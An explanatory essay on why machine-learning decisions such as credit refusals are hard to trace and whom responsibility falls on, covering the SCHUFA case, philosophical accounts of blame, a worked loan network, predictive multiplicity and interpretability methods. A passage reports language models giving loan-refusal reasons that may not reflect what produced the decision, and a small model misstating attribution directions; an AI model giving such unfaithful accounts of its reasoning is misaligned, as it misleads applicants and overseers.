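# Why machine-learning decisions are hard to trace to their designers, and whom "the human in the loop" is meant to identify

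## Tracing and responsibility: the basic ideas

Machine learning produces a computer program from examples instead of from rules written by engineers. The engineers supply past cases, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit those cases. The result is called a trained model. Lenders, hospitals and employers use trained models to make or shape decisions about people, and some of those decisions do harm. People then want to know why the system produced its output and who, if anyone, is responsible. A common answer to the second question is to keep a "human in the loop", a person whose action or approval is part of how an automated decision takes effect.

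A refused loan shows how hard both questions can be. In Germany, a lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit-scoring company. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96 according to Verfassungsblog (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it used or how much each counted. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

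It was unclear whom OQ could ask for an explanation and whom she could blame. The lender had made the decision but, as the German court that referred the case pointed out, did not have the details of the calculation. SCHUFA, which did have them, said it had made no decision. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (wording as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons). EU data protection law gives people subject to such decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, so the ruling gave OQ a much better claim to an explanation from SCHUFA. It did not establish that anyone deserved blame, which the court had not been asked to decide.

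### What there is to trace

Tracing an AI decision means following it back to its causes, but different people may look for different causes. An engineer may want to know the mechanism, meaning which of a loan applicant's details moved her score and through which weights. A statistician may want to know which past borrowers' records in the training data led the model to treat a detail like hers as a bad sign. A regulator will usually want to identify the people who chose those records, tested the model, and set the score below which the lender refuses a loan.

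Much of the writing on accountability concerns the people involved. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reports that the computer scientist Joshua Kroll ties traceability to whether we can understand an algorithm's outputs through the process that designed and developed it. He asks for things like structured logs and a reproducible design process. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises Singh, Cobbe and Norval's idea of "decision provenance", which is to follow data across the technical and organisational boundaries between systems, because inspecting the model alone will miss what came in from elsewhere and what happened to the output afterwards. OQ's explanation was lost at such a boundary, between the company that had the formula and the one handling the loan.

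Finding one of these targets does not guarantee finding another. OQ could name the company that computed her score, but that did not reveal the mechanism. If SCHUFA had published every factor and weighting, she could have worked out how each detail affected her score, but not who decided that the detail should count or whether anyone had checked that it predicted anything. A list of the past borrowers whose records most influenced her score would not have told her how the model combined those records or who had judged them fit to learn from.

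Her case is also easier than many because the obstacle was secrecy, and somebody at SCHUFA could presumably have looked up the weightings. The judgment refers only to "mathematical and statistical procedures", so the score need not have come from a trained model. A company that uses a large trained model may be unable to explain a refusal even with access to all its own files. This inability to tell why a system produced a given output is called opacity.

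Even a complete trace may not show whether a decision was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a study of software that AI agents write and humans approve, distinguishes showing how things relate from showing that the evidence available at the time justified a step. For example, a log may record that a manager approved the scoring model on a certain day, but not whether the manager had good grounds for approving it.

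### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" also has several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The paper distinguishes causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible, and it divides moral responsibility into authorship of an outcome and deserving sanction for it. For a decision like OQ's, we need to distinguish causing it, answering for it, deserving blame for it, and being liable for it. Role duties matter mainly as a standard that someone can fail to meet.

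**Causing** is the widest sense. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose a mistaken record of an unpaid bill, a scoring formula and a lender's cut-off together suffice for a refusal, but the formula and the cut-off would not suffice without the record. Then the record is a cause, and so are the clerk who entered it and the manager who set the cut-off. An outcome can have many causes under this test, and in any large organisation many people will count as causes. A person can also be a cause without being at fault, as in the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect.

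**Answering for** a decision means being the person from whom others can properly demand reasons. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares two loan applicants. One deals with a human adviser and can ask for the adviser's reasons, reject them as bad, and go to a supervisor or a regulator. The other deals with a computer that can process only the inputs it has fields for, so it may have no way to receive a request for reasons.

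Porter and colleagues think it reasonable to ask people to answer for an outcome, by giving their reasons, only when it was an exercise of their own voluntary agency, which they say requires control and knowledge. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports Helen Nissenbaum's looser view that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology does without being responsible for it. If Nissenbaum is right, a company can make someone answerable for a model's outputs simply by appointing them, even though the appointment gives them no control over the model.

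**Deserving blame**, or blameworthiness, makes resentment and demands for an apology appropriate. A blameworthy person is answerable and has also fallen short of a duty, or of the care that people owe one another. A loan officer who correctly refuses an applicant and explains why is answerable for the refusal but has done nothing wrong.

**Liability** is a legal duty to pay or to be punished. In the common law of negligence, it requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Other forms of liability require less. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally.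 A court can therefore order someone to pay when nobody deserves blame, so a compensation order is poor evidence that anyone has traced the decision to a culpable choice.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually put two conditions on blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls them the control condition and the epistemic condition, also known as the knowledge condition. Both go back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which treats actions done under compulsion or because of ignorance as involuntary.

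The first condition for responsibility is control. If a bus brakes hard and a standing passenger lands on someone's foot, the passenger caused the injury but had no control over it, much like Aristotle's man whom the wind carries off. But pressure alone does not remove control. Sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm would rather keep it, but Aristotle counts the act as closer to voluntary than involuntary because they could choose whether to do it.

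The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the role of knowledge in responsibility with an imagined case. John presses a button on the wall of a gym, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had full control of his finger, but he did not know he was starting a treadmill, and that seems to excuse him.

Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen for his excuse to fail. Some hold that he must have foreseen the kind of event that occurred, a broken arm, while others require only that he foresaw that someone might get hurt. The difference matters little in John's case, but it could determine whether a developer is to blame for what a trained model does. A developer may know that the model will refuse some creditworthy people without knowing which people, or on what grounds. That might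 be enough knowledge for blame under the looser requirement, but probably not under the stricter one.

Ignorance also fails as an excuse when it is the person's own fault. Suppose the gym gave John a booklet about the equipment and he threw it away unread, or a sign above the button explained what it did. Most philosophers would then blame him for the injury to Mary's arm because of his earlier failure to read the information. Aristotle mentions lawmakers who doubled the penalties for drunken offenders because the offenders could have stayed sober.

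Philosophers also use "tracing" to mean following blame back to an earlier choice, which is different from tracing an output. An engineer might trace a refusal back through the weights and the data and find no culpable choice. An investigator might quickly find one, such as a decision to launch an untested model, without ever learning how the model arrived at the refusal.

### The operator, the manufacturer and the candle

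There is a settled way of dividing responsibility for ordinary machines, which *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) derives from the control condition. The manufacturer states in the operating manual what the machine will do in normal use, and in response to what. This lets the operator handle the machine predictably, so the manual in effect transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. By switching the machine on and using it as specified, the operator accepts responsibility for what it does. If the machine departs from its specification, it is defective and the manufacturer is responsible.

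The manual need not exist on paper. Candles come without one, but practically everyone knows how to use them and what they may do. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is fully responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because the common understanding of candles does not include explosions and the user had no control over the explosion.

Sometimes the traditional division of responsibility leaves nobody to blame. Matthias describes a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take twenty minutes, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle drops into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society covers the loss through arrangements like taxation and insurance, as it does with other accidents. Harm that is nobody's fault therefore predates machines that learn. Matthias argues that the traditional division doesn't cover these machines,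 because their makers can no longer predict what they will do.

A weakness of the division is that it is a better guide to who must answer and pay than to who deserves blame. Matthias acknowledges that he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but they can differ in the candle example. A candle maker who took every reasonable care may still owe compensation for the explosion under strict product liability, yet it would be odd to resent them.

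It also depends heavily on the manual, because control of a device passes to its user only if the user also receives the relevant knowledge. In OQ's case, the lender resembles the operator and SCHUFA the manufacturer, but the lender received a score without the information needed to explain it.

### The IBM maxim

People who argue for keeping humans in charge of decisions often quote a page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training document, which says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

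Nobody seems to have the original page. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) believes that the image first appeared online in February 2017, posted by a Twitter user called bumblebike, who said it came from internal training in 1979. The same user later wrote that a flood had destroyed the page in 2019. Jonty Wareing asked IBM's corporate archives about it, and their reference desk searched several times and found nothing. Branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. An article on IBM's website, *AI decision-making* (Bonderud), now opens with the line and credits it to "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but it adds no evidence because it doesn't identify a particular manual.

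The photographs are more helpful. In *IBM*, a thread on the forum Metabunk, posters reproduce text that shows through the paper. It lists a computer's "mandate": whatever authority its surroundings grant it, a responsibility to perform as the programmer directed, and, for accountability, "none whatsoever". A hoaxer is unlikely to have added this text, so the page is probably a real training handout, though its date and its link to IBM still rest on one person's word.

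The maxim assumes that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Without that assumption, a computer's inability to be accountable does not imply that it must not decide. A poster in the *IBM* thread rejects the assumption, arguing that whoever delegated authority to the tool is accountable for the result. The premise that computers cannot be accountable is stronger. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, so a system can cause harm but cannot be liable or blameworthy for it. Lechterman reports that Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders disagree, counting an AI system as accountable because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. But this accountability is limited, since deleting a scoring model would give OQ neither reasons nor an apology.

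If a machine cannot be held responsible for a decision, a person has to be, and the human in the loop is the usual candidate. Bonderud recommends keeping one, and suggests that staff could approve each action before the AI takes it or occasionally review how its decisions turned out. Only approval in advance gives anyone a chance to stop a particular refusal.

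## How a decision comes out of weights that nobody wrote

A lender that writes its own rules can trace a refusal by reading them. Suppose it refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. Somebody wrote each of those rules, so if an applicant who has just moved house asks why the lender chose two years, someone on its staff ought to know, even if the number was a guess.

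A trained model contains no such line. An invented network small enough to calculate by hand helps show what a model contains instead.

### A network of nine numbers

The network takes three facts about a loan applicant, each on a scale from 0 to 1. This applicant has 0.6 for income, 0.5 for debt, and 0.2 for years at her current address (say, four years out of a maximum of twenty). The network combines these facts in two ways, producing two intermediate values. Engineers call these values hidden units because they appear in neither the application nor the decision.

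- Hidden unit 1 = 2.0 × income − 1.0 × debt + 0.5 × years = 0.8
- Hidden unit 2 = −1.0 × income + 2.0 × debt − 1.0 × years = 0.2

Any negative result becomes 0, so a unit can switch off. The network then combines the two units into a score.

- Score = 1.0 × unit 1 − 3.0 × unit 2 − 0.3 = −0.1

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into an estimated probability of repayment, here about 0.475. The lender approves loans at 0.5 or above, so it refuses this one.

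The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had lived at her address for six years instead of four. It would also have approved it if she had owed less, and then the two extra years would hardly have mattered.

| Income | Debt | Years at address | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.475 | Refuse |
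| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | Approve |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Approve |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.68 | Approve |

At her actual level of debt, two more years at the address raise the score by 0.35. At the lower level, they raise it by only 0.05. The difference comes from unit 2, which is on only when twice the debt exceeds income plus years at address. While it is on, years at address affects the score through both units, at a rate of 3.5. When it is off, years at address affects the score only through unit 1, at a rate of 0.5.

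Algebra gives the rule that the network applies to people like her. When both units are on, the score is 5 × income − 7 × debt + 3.5 × years − 0.3. When unit 2 is off, it is 2 × income − debt + 0.5 × years − 0.3. None of the network's nine numbers is 5, 7 or 3.5. No single weight determines how much a stable address counts, because that depends on several weights together and on the rest of the application.

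### How training sets the weights

Nobody typed in the −3.0. Training usually starts from random weights and corrects them step by step. Suppose the same details belonged to a past borrower in the training data, who repaid. The correct output was then 1 and the network's was 0.475, so the error is 0.475 − 1 = −0.525. The training procedure changes each of the two output weights by a simple rule:

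- New weight = old weight − learning rate × error × value of the unit

An engineer picks the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the steps. At a rate of 0.1, the weight on unit 1 goes from 1.0 to 1.042, and the weight on unit 2 goes from −3.0 to about −2.990. The weight on unit 1 moves further because unit 1 had the larger value for this borrower.

The same step adjusts the constant and the six weights inside the hidden units, each in proportion to how much a small change in it would have altered the score. After all nine numbers have changed, the network gives this borrower a probability of about 0.58. Its outputs for other people also change. For an applicant with an income of 0.5, debt of 0.4 and 0.1 for years at address, the probability rises from 0.44 to 0.53. The lender would now approve this applicant's loan because another borrower repaid theirs.

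A real training run takes many steps, which are usually smaller and average over a batch of examples. Only the new weights remain after each step. A different borrower, for whom unit 1 was 1.2 and the error −0.35, would also have moved the first output weight from 1.0 to 1.042. The weights therefore don't record which example caused which change, and even estimating this requires separate methods such as influence functions. The engineers wrote the update rule and picked the learning rate, but none of them considered whether −3.0 was a fair weight for unit 2.

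### From nine weights to billions

With two hidden units, a patient reader can write out the whole rule. Each added unit can be on or off, so a network with twenty hidden units, given enough inputs, can have over a million on-off patterns, each with its own formula.

A network with twenty hidden units is still tiny. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tests language models with 7 to 8 billion weights on real US mortgage applications, and the most capable models are larger. A person reading one weight a second without stopping would need about 250 years to read 8 billion of them, before doing any of the algebra.

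When a lender uses a language model to assess a loan application, software splits the text into fragments and turns each fragment into a long list of numbers. No input is marked "debt". The model passes the lists through dozens of layers of weighted combinations, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next fragment. The lender can base a decision on the probabilities of words such as "approve" and "deny". The weights were set mostly by training the model to predict the next word in general text, so the examples behind a refusal include a vast amount of writing that has nothing to do with loans.

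Unlike the small network, a language model can give reasons in words. But those reasons come from the same weights as the decision, and may not describe what produced it. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, the models' reasons for refusal overlapped little with those of the real lenders, averaging between 0.21 and 0.40, where 1 means identical lists. That alone does not show that the models misreported their reasons, since they may have refused people for different reasons than the lenders did. More troublingly, when the researchers presented the same application with the home in a White neighbourhood and in a minority one, most of the reasons the models added for the minority version were ones the lender had never cited, although the effect on the overlap was small.

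### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when SCHUFA declined to tell OQ how much each factor counted. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or a table of weights. The third remains even for an expert with full access, because mathematics that adjusts enormous numbers of variables at once does not match the way people reason and attach meaning to things.

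Publishing the nine numbers would end any secrecy about the small loan network, and a page of arithmetic would help most readers follow it despite their lack of technical skill. Neither would do much to explain a model with billions of weights. Burrell looked at a network that recognises handwritten digits and found that its hidden units did not correspond to features a person might look for, such as a loop or a horizontal bar. The loan network has a mild version of this problem. Unit 2 switches on for people whose debt is high compared with their income and time at their address, and we might label it "overstretched and unsettled". But nobody set up the training procedure to look for that idea, and the units of a larger network may not fit any label. Researchers have developed methods that partly explain a model from its internal workings.

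### From coder to creator

Matthias, who derived the division of responsibility between operators and manufacturers, thinks machine learning has changed the programmer's role. In conventional software, the programmer is a coder who sets the machine's behaviour statement by statement. Anyone with access can inspect the program, and its errors are the programmer's.

Programmers have progressively less control over expert systems, neural networks and genetic programming. The programmer of an expert system, which draws conclusions from a stored list of facts and rules, may not know the order in which the system will apply the rules, but can still read and correct every one of them. A neural network has only a matrix of weights, so the programmer must work out what it will do by feeding it test cases. In genetic programming, a machine produces even the code, through random variation and selection,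 and the programmer becomes a "creator of software organisms".

Matthias concludes that makers cannot predict their machines, but unreadable weights are only part of his reason. Several of his examples also keep learning while in use. He imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias acknowledges that traditional neural networks have separate training and application phases, but he expects that practically useful machines will combine them.

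Many deployed models have kept it. RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending, is an extreme case. According to Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, it combines 43 weighted features in a single formula, much like the loan network without its hidden units. Working out who reoffended is so laborious that the tool often lacks up-to-date training data, and the formula does not change from one prisoner to the next.

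A developer whose model has fixed weights can predict its output for any case they think to try. They could have entered the refused applicant's details before release and obtained exactly 0.475. But they cannot try every possible applicant, and they have no short description of the model's behaviour to put in a manual. The developer does lose control, though less than the lift manufacturer does, and their choice of test cases matters a great deal as a result.

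### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Training data often don't determine the final weights, so another competent developer could have ended up with a network that made substantially different decisions. If the weight on unit 2 had come out at −2.4 instead of −3.0, the applicant's score would have been 0.02 and the lender would have approved her loan. The two networks might still have been right equally often about the lender's other customers.

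Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models with similar overall accuracy give different outputs for the same person. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that it can arise wherever models make errors, because the models can be wrong about different people. Two models that each judge 90 of 100 borrowers correctly can disagree on as many as 20 of the 100. For a single person, Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a "conflict ratio", the share of comparably accurate models that are in the minority about that person. If 30 of 50 models refuse an applicant and 20 approve her, the ratio is 0.4. The maximum, 0.5, means an even split.

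The diagnosis a neural network gives some patients can depend on the random weights it starts training with. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of the 20 combinations of five kinds of medical image and four network designs. The 50 networks in each group had the same training data and differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the most accurate one in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, in one of the blood-cell combinations, to 50%, in one of the breast-ultrasound combinations.

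The 50% figure counts every image on which at least one of the 50 networks dissented, so it does not mean that any two networks disagree about half the patients. The ultrasound networks were "equally accurate" only in a loose sense. In one combination their measured accuracy differed by up to 16%, though the tests could not show that any was truly better. More accurate networks also tend to disagree less. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger design for the ultrasound images, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points.

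Results differ in other applications. Singh and Castillo built new risk models from data on about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons, and found that models with similar accuracy but different coefficients agreed about individual prisoners far more than they would in the theoretical worst case. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two college admissions models on slightly different past data. The two were about equally accurate, but they put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, counting shifts of a single tenth. To find out how arbitrary a model's decisions are, someone has to train alternative models and compare them, because accuracy alone doesn't show it.

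Even one set of weights can give different decisions for the same person. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares runs of the same fitted models in numerical formats that round more or less coarsely, and finds that the decisions for some people changed with the format.

If an equally accurate model would have approved a loan, accuracy cannot be the lender's reason for refusing it. This weakens the most natural defence of a refusal, that the model is accurate. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this problem to a 2022 paper by Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas.

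### Kroll's reply

Joshua Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, says that calling these systems inscrutable is a "category error", because it treats a decision as the work of a mechanism when people built the mechanism for a purpose and judged it fit to use. Others can examine the reasons for that judgement by asking who set the requirements, which alternatives the builders considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice.

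The loan network raises several such questions. Someone decided that it should predict repayment rather than, say, whether the loan would leave the borrower better off. Someone chose the past borrowers for the training data and included years at an address as an input. Kroll imagines a credit model that relies on how well applicants dress. Smart clothes may correlate with a good income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, and he thinks a proper review should reject the model however accurate it is.

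Someone also set the cut-off at 0.5, and that choice is not hidden in the weights. At 0.45 the applicant would have had her loan. The cut-off balances lending to people who default against refusing people who would have repaid. If the lender cares only about profit, the break-even probability of repayment is the loss on a default divided by the sum of that loss and the profit on a repaid loan. A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense if they are equal. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the cut-off should be 0.8. Matthias himself describes a lung cancer detector whose designers made it treat doubtful cells as cancerous because they considered a false alarm less dangerous than a missed cancer.

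Outsiders can often learn a good deal about a system without seeing its design. Kroll cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The reporters compared the tool's ratings with later arrests and found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

Kroll and Matthias disagree most sharply about foresight. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of how often a machine fails as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because it guarantees nothing about the next case. Kroll points out that doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, and we still hold them to a standard of care. Kroll's argument is stronger for the decision to release a model, because a lender that knows its model's error rate at release has accepted that rate.

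His reply is weaker on the individual refusal. He concedes that learned mechanisms are generally hard to understand, but argues that using one without first working out what it should capture is a choice, and possibly malpractice. That argument applies to the lender's choice of data, inputs, cut-off and tests. But nobody chose the −3.0, or chose to make a stable address count seven times as much for applicants with heavier debts. We can ask whether anyone checked for such an effect, but we would learn only about the lender's testing.

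An auditor who checks only a model's outputs can also miss what those outputs depend on. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2020 study by Anders and colleagues of two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for every case in the data. Gender influenced the predictions of one, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

Random choices in training are even harder for Kroll's approach to handle. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) likens a developer's arbitrary design choices to a coin flip whose result stays in the model. An investigator might find the engineer who set the random starting weights for a diagnostic network, but the engineer would have no reason to give for those particular weights. Kroll could fairly answer that the developer should at least record them, since he holds that engineers can make any computer system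 reproducible, including one that uses randomness. The same goes for the numerical format. But even a perfect record of a random choice does not justify what followed from it.

Releasing a single model after training, without finding out where equally accurate models disagree, is still a choice that can be examined. Frohnapfel and colleagues regard multiplicity as inherent in training, not as a failure by the developer, but they recommend storing a small number of alternative models so that the organisation using the system can identify the people on whom the models disagree and bring in human oversight for those cases. If the alternatives had split evenly over the loan applicant, the lender would have known before refusing her that it could as easily have approved her.

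## Tracing a decision through the weights

Nobody chose a trained model's weights one by one, but researchers can still partly work out how the weights handled a particular case. One approach, feature attribution, scores how much each input contributed to a single output. Researchers change the inputs, rerun the model and compare the results, often without looking inside it. In the other approach, mechanistic interpretability, they look inside the model for components that seem to represent particular concepts, then change those components to test whether they do.

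Lenders mostly use attribution, which *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes as close to a default in credit risk management. US law gives lenders a reason to use it, because they must state the "principal reasons" for refusing someone credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that these must be factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The notice is meant partly to discourage discrimination, which it could not do if lenders could give a harmless reason in place of the real one. But the law requires much less than a full trace. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose its own method of picking the reasons.

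### Dividing up a refusal

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from cooperative game theory. Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference between two outputs as the payoff.

The applicant whom the small loan network refused had debt of 0.5, 0.2 for years at her address, and a score of −0.10. An approved applicant with the same income had debt of 0.3, 0.3 for years at address, and a score of 0.75, which leaves a gap of −0.85. We can divide this gap between debt and years at address by starting with the approved applicant's details and swapping in the refused applicant's, one at a time, in every possible order.

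| Order of swapping | Change due to debt | Change due to years at address |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.75 to 0.25 = −0.50 | 0.25 to −0.10 = −0.35 |
| Years first | 0.70 to −0.10 = −0.80 | 0.75 to 0.70 = −0.05 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −0.65 | −0.20 |

The two averages add up to the whole gap, and debt comes out as the main reason for the refusal. Twenty inputs would have over two quintillion possible orders. These involve only about a million distinct combinations of inputs, but evaluating them all is still a lot of work for one applicant, so programs such as KernelSHAP usually evaluate a random sample.

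The main reason depends heavily on which applicant the lender uses for comparison. Suppose the lender had picked an approved applicant with the same income and the same debt of 0.5, but 0.3 for years at address. That person scores 0.25, so the gap is −0.35, and all of it comes from years at address. The arithmetic is correct in both comparisons, but the main reason changes from debt to a short stay at one address.

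One remedy is to average over many comparisons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each declined applicant with 50 passing applicants from a band near the cut-off (30 in one dataset), and takes the group of characteristics with the largest average share as the leading candidate reason. Someone still has to choose the comparison applicants. The method also doesn't check whether the combinations of characteristics it creates are plausible, so it could in principle score a 22-year-old with thirty years at one address.

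LIME, the other popular method, makes many random changes to the applicant's details and fits a straight-line formula to the outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original. For the refused applicant, if the changes were small enough, the formula's coefficients would be −7 for debt and 3.5 for years at address. These numbers are also correct, but they are the rates at which her score responds to each detail, not shares of the −0.85.

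### How far to trust an attribution

Different methods often explain the same decision differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlations were below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order. Pratama and Tseng found a similar disagreement with a model built on 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the correlation between their rankings was 0.43, which could have been chance. These rankings were averaged over samples of applicants, so they don't show how often the two methods would give the same person different reasons.

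Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods compute different quantities. A simpler method might change one of the refused applicant's details to the approved applicant's value and record how far her score rises. This gives 0.80 for debt and 0.35 for years at address. The sum, 1.15, exceeds the 0.85 gap because high debt makes a short stay count for more, and this method counts their joint effect in both figures. Shapley values split the joint effect between them. *GRANITE* (2026) cites the treatment of such interactions and the treatment of correlated inputs as two main sources of disagreement. Better engineering won't remove the problem entirely, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also reports a proof that no method can satisfy a short list of intuitively desirable properties in full.

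This is little comfort to the applicant, because if several defensible methods give different principal reasons, a lender can pick the method whose reasons suit it.

Other disagreement is noise. KernelSHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that rerunning either one on an unchanged input changes the attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines how explanations can also differ between models that make the same predictions. The method may not be at fault in such cases, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways, as with the two credit models, only one of which relied on gender.

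Two explanation methods can agree because they share a mistake. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that agreement alone cannot establish that either method is faithful to the model. A better test needs cases where the right answer is known in advance. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, built such cases from artificial images, tables and time series. They removed one component of an input, such as the wings from a drawing of a bird, and took the change in the model's output as the component's true importance. They tested nine widely used methods this way and found "significant limitations".

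This is a much better test than checking whether an explanation reproduces the model's output, since contradictory explanations can all do that. But it depends on one definition of importance. By the one-at-a-time standard, the correct importance of the refused applicant's debt is 0.80, so a perfectly computed Shapley value of 0.65 would count as an error. A low score can therefore mean either that a method is inaccurate or that it defines importance differently.

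An explanation written for the applicant can also misstate the attribution. Pratama and Tseng gave their attribution scores to a language model to write a short explanation in plain English. In one case they audited, the model described three factors as raising the risk when, according to the scores, they lowered it. An applicant who received that explanation might have tried to fix things that were already in their favour. The model was Phi-2, which is very small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

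### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the values a model computes on its way to an output. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, records how strongly one hidden unit (usually called a neuron) responds to each, and looks for what the inputs with the strongest responses have in common. This suggests what the neuron stands for. The researcher then changes the neuron's value and checks whether the output changes as expected.

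The loan network's unit 2 seemed to pick out applicants who were "overstretched and unsettled". Setting it to 0 for the refused applicant raises her score from −0.10 to 0.50 and her estimated probability of repayment to 0.62, so the lender would approve her. She was therefore refused because of unit 2's effect on her score. Confirming the label requires a separate check that the unit is on for people who fit the description and off for those who don't, which this experiment did not test.

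Researchers can easily find convincing explanations of a network that may be wrong. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, say that AI researchers have reported many similar artefacts. Feature attribution, several mechanistic methods and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

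For several years the larger obstacle was that single neurons in big networks seemed to make no sense. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron in a lender's model responded to both unpaid bills and Portuguese surnames, someone who learned that it drove a refusal still wouldn't know which of the two had mattered.

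The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that this need not hurt performance, because concepts that share neurons will seldom interfere if each is rarely active. On this view, studying neurons one at a time could not work.

Researchers responded by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to untangle the first. It rewrites a group of neurons' values as a longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once, and learns to rebuild the original values from that list. In a 2023 paper in its Transformer Circuits Thread series, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using lists of 512 to about 131,000 features. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing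 language models into understandable components*, longer lists reveal subtler properties.

The features were often easier to interpret than the neurons, but a researcher who uses them is studying an imperfect reconstruction of the model.

### How legible are networks?

By the end of 2025, one of the leading teams had given up on complete explanation as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they were disappointed by progress, including their own, towards reverse-engineering whole networks. Sparse autoencoders still had large reconstruction errors that showed no sign of disappearing. The team had expected detectors built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Experiments that disable a component were also hard to interpret, because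 other parts of a network can compensate for the loss.

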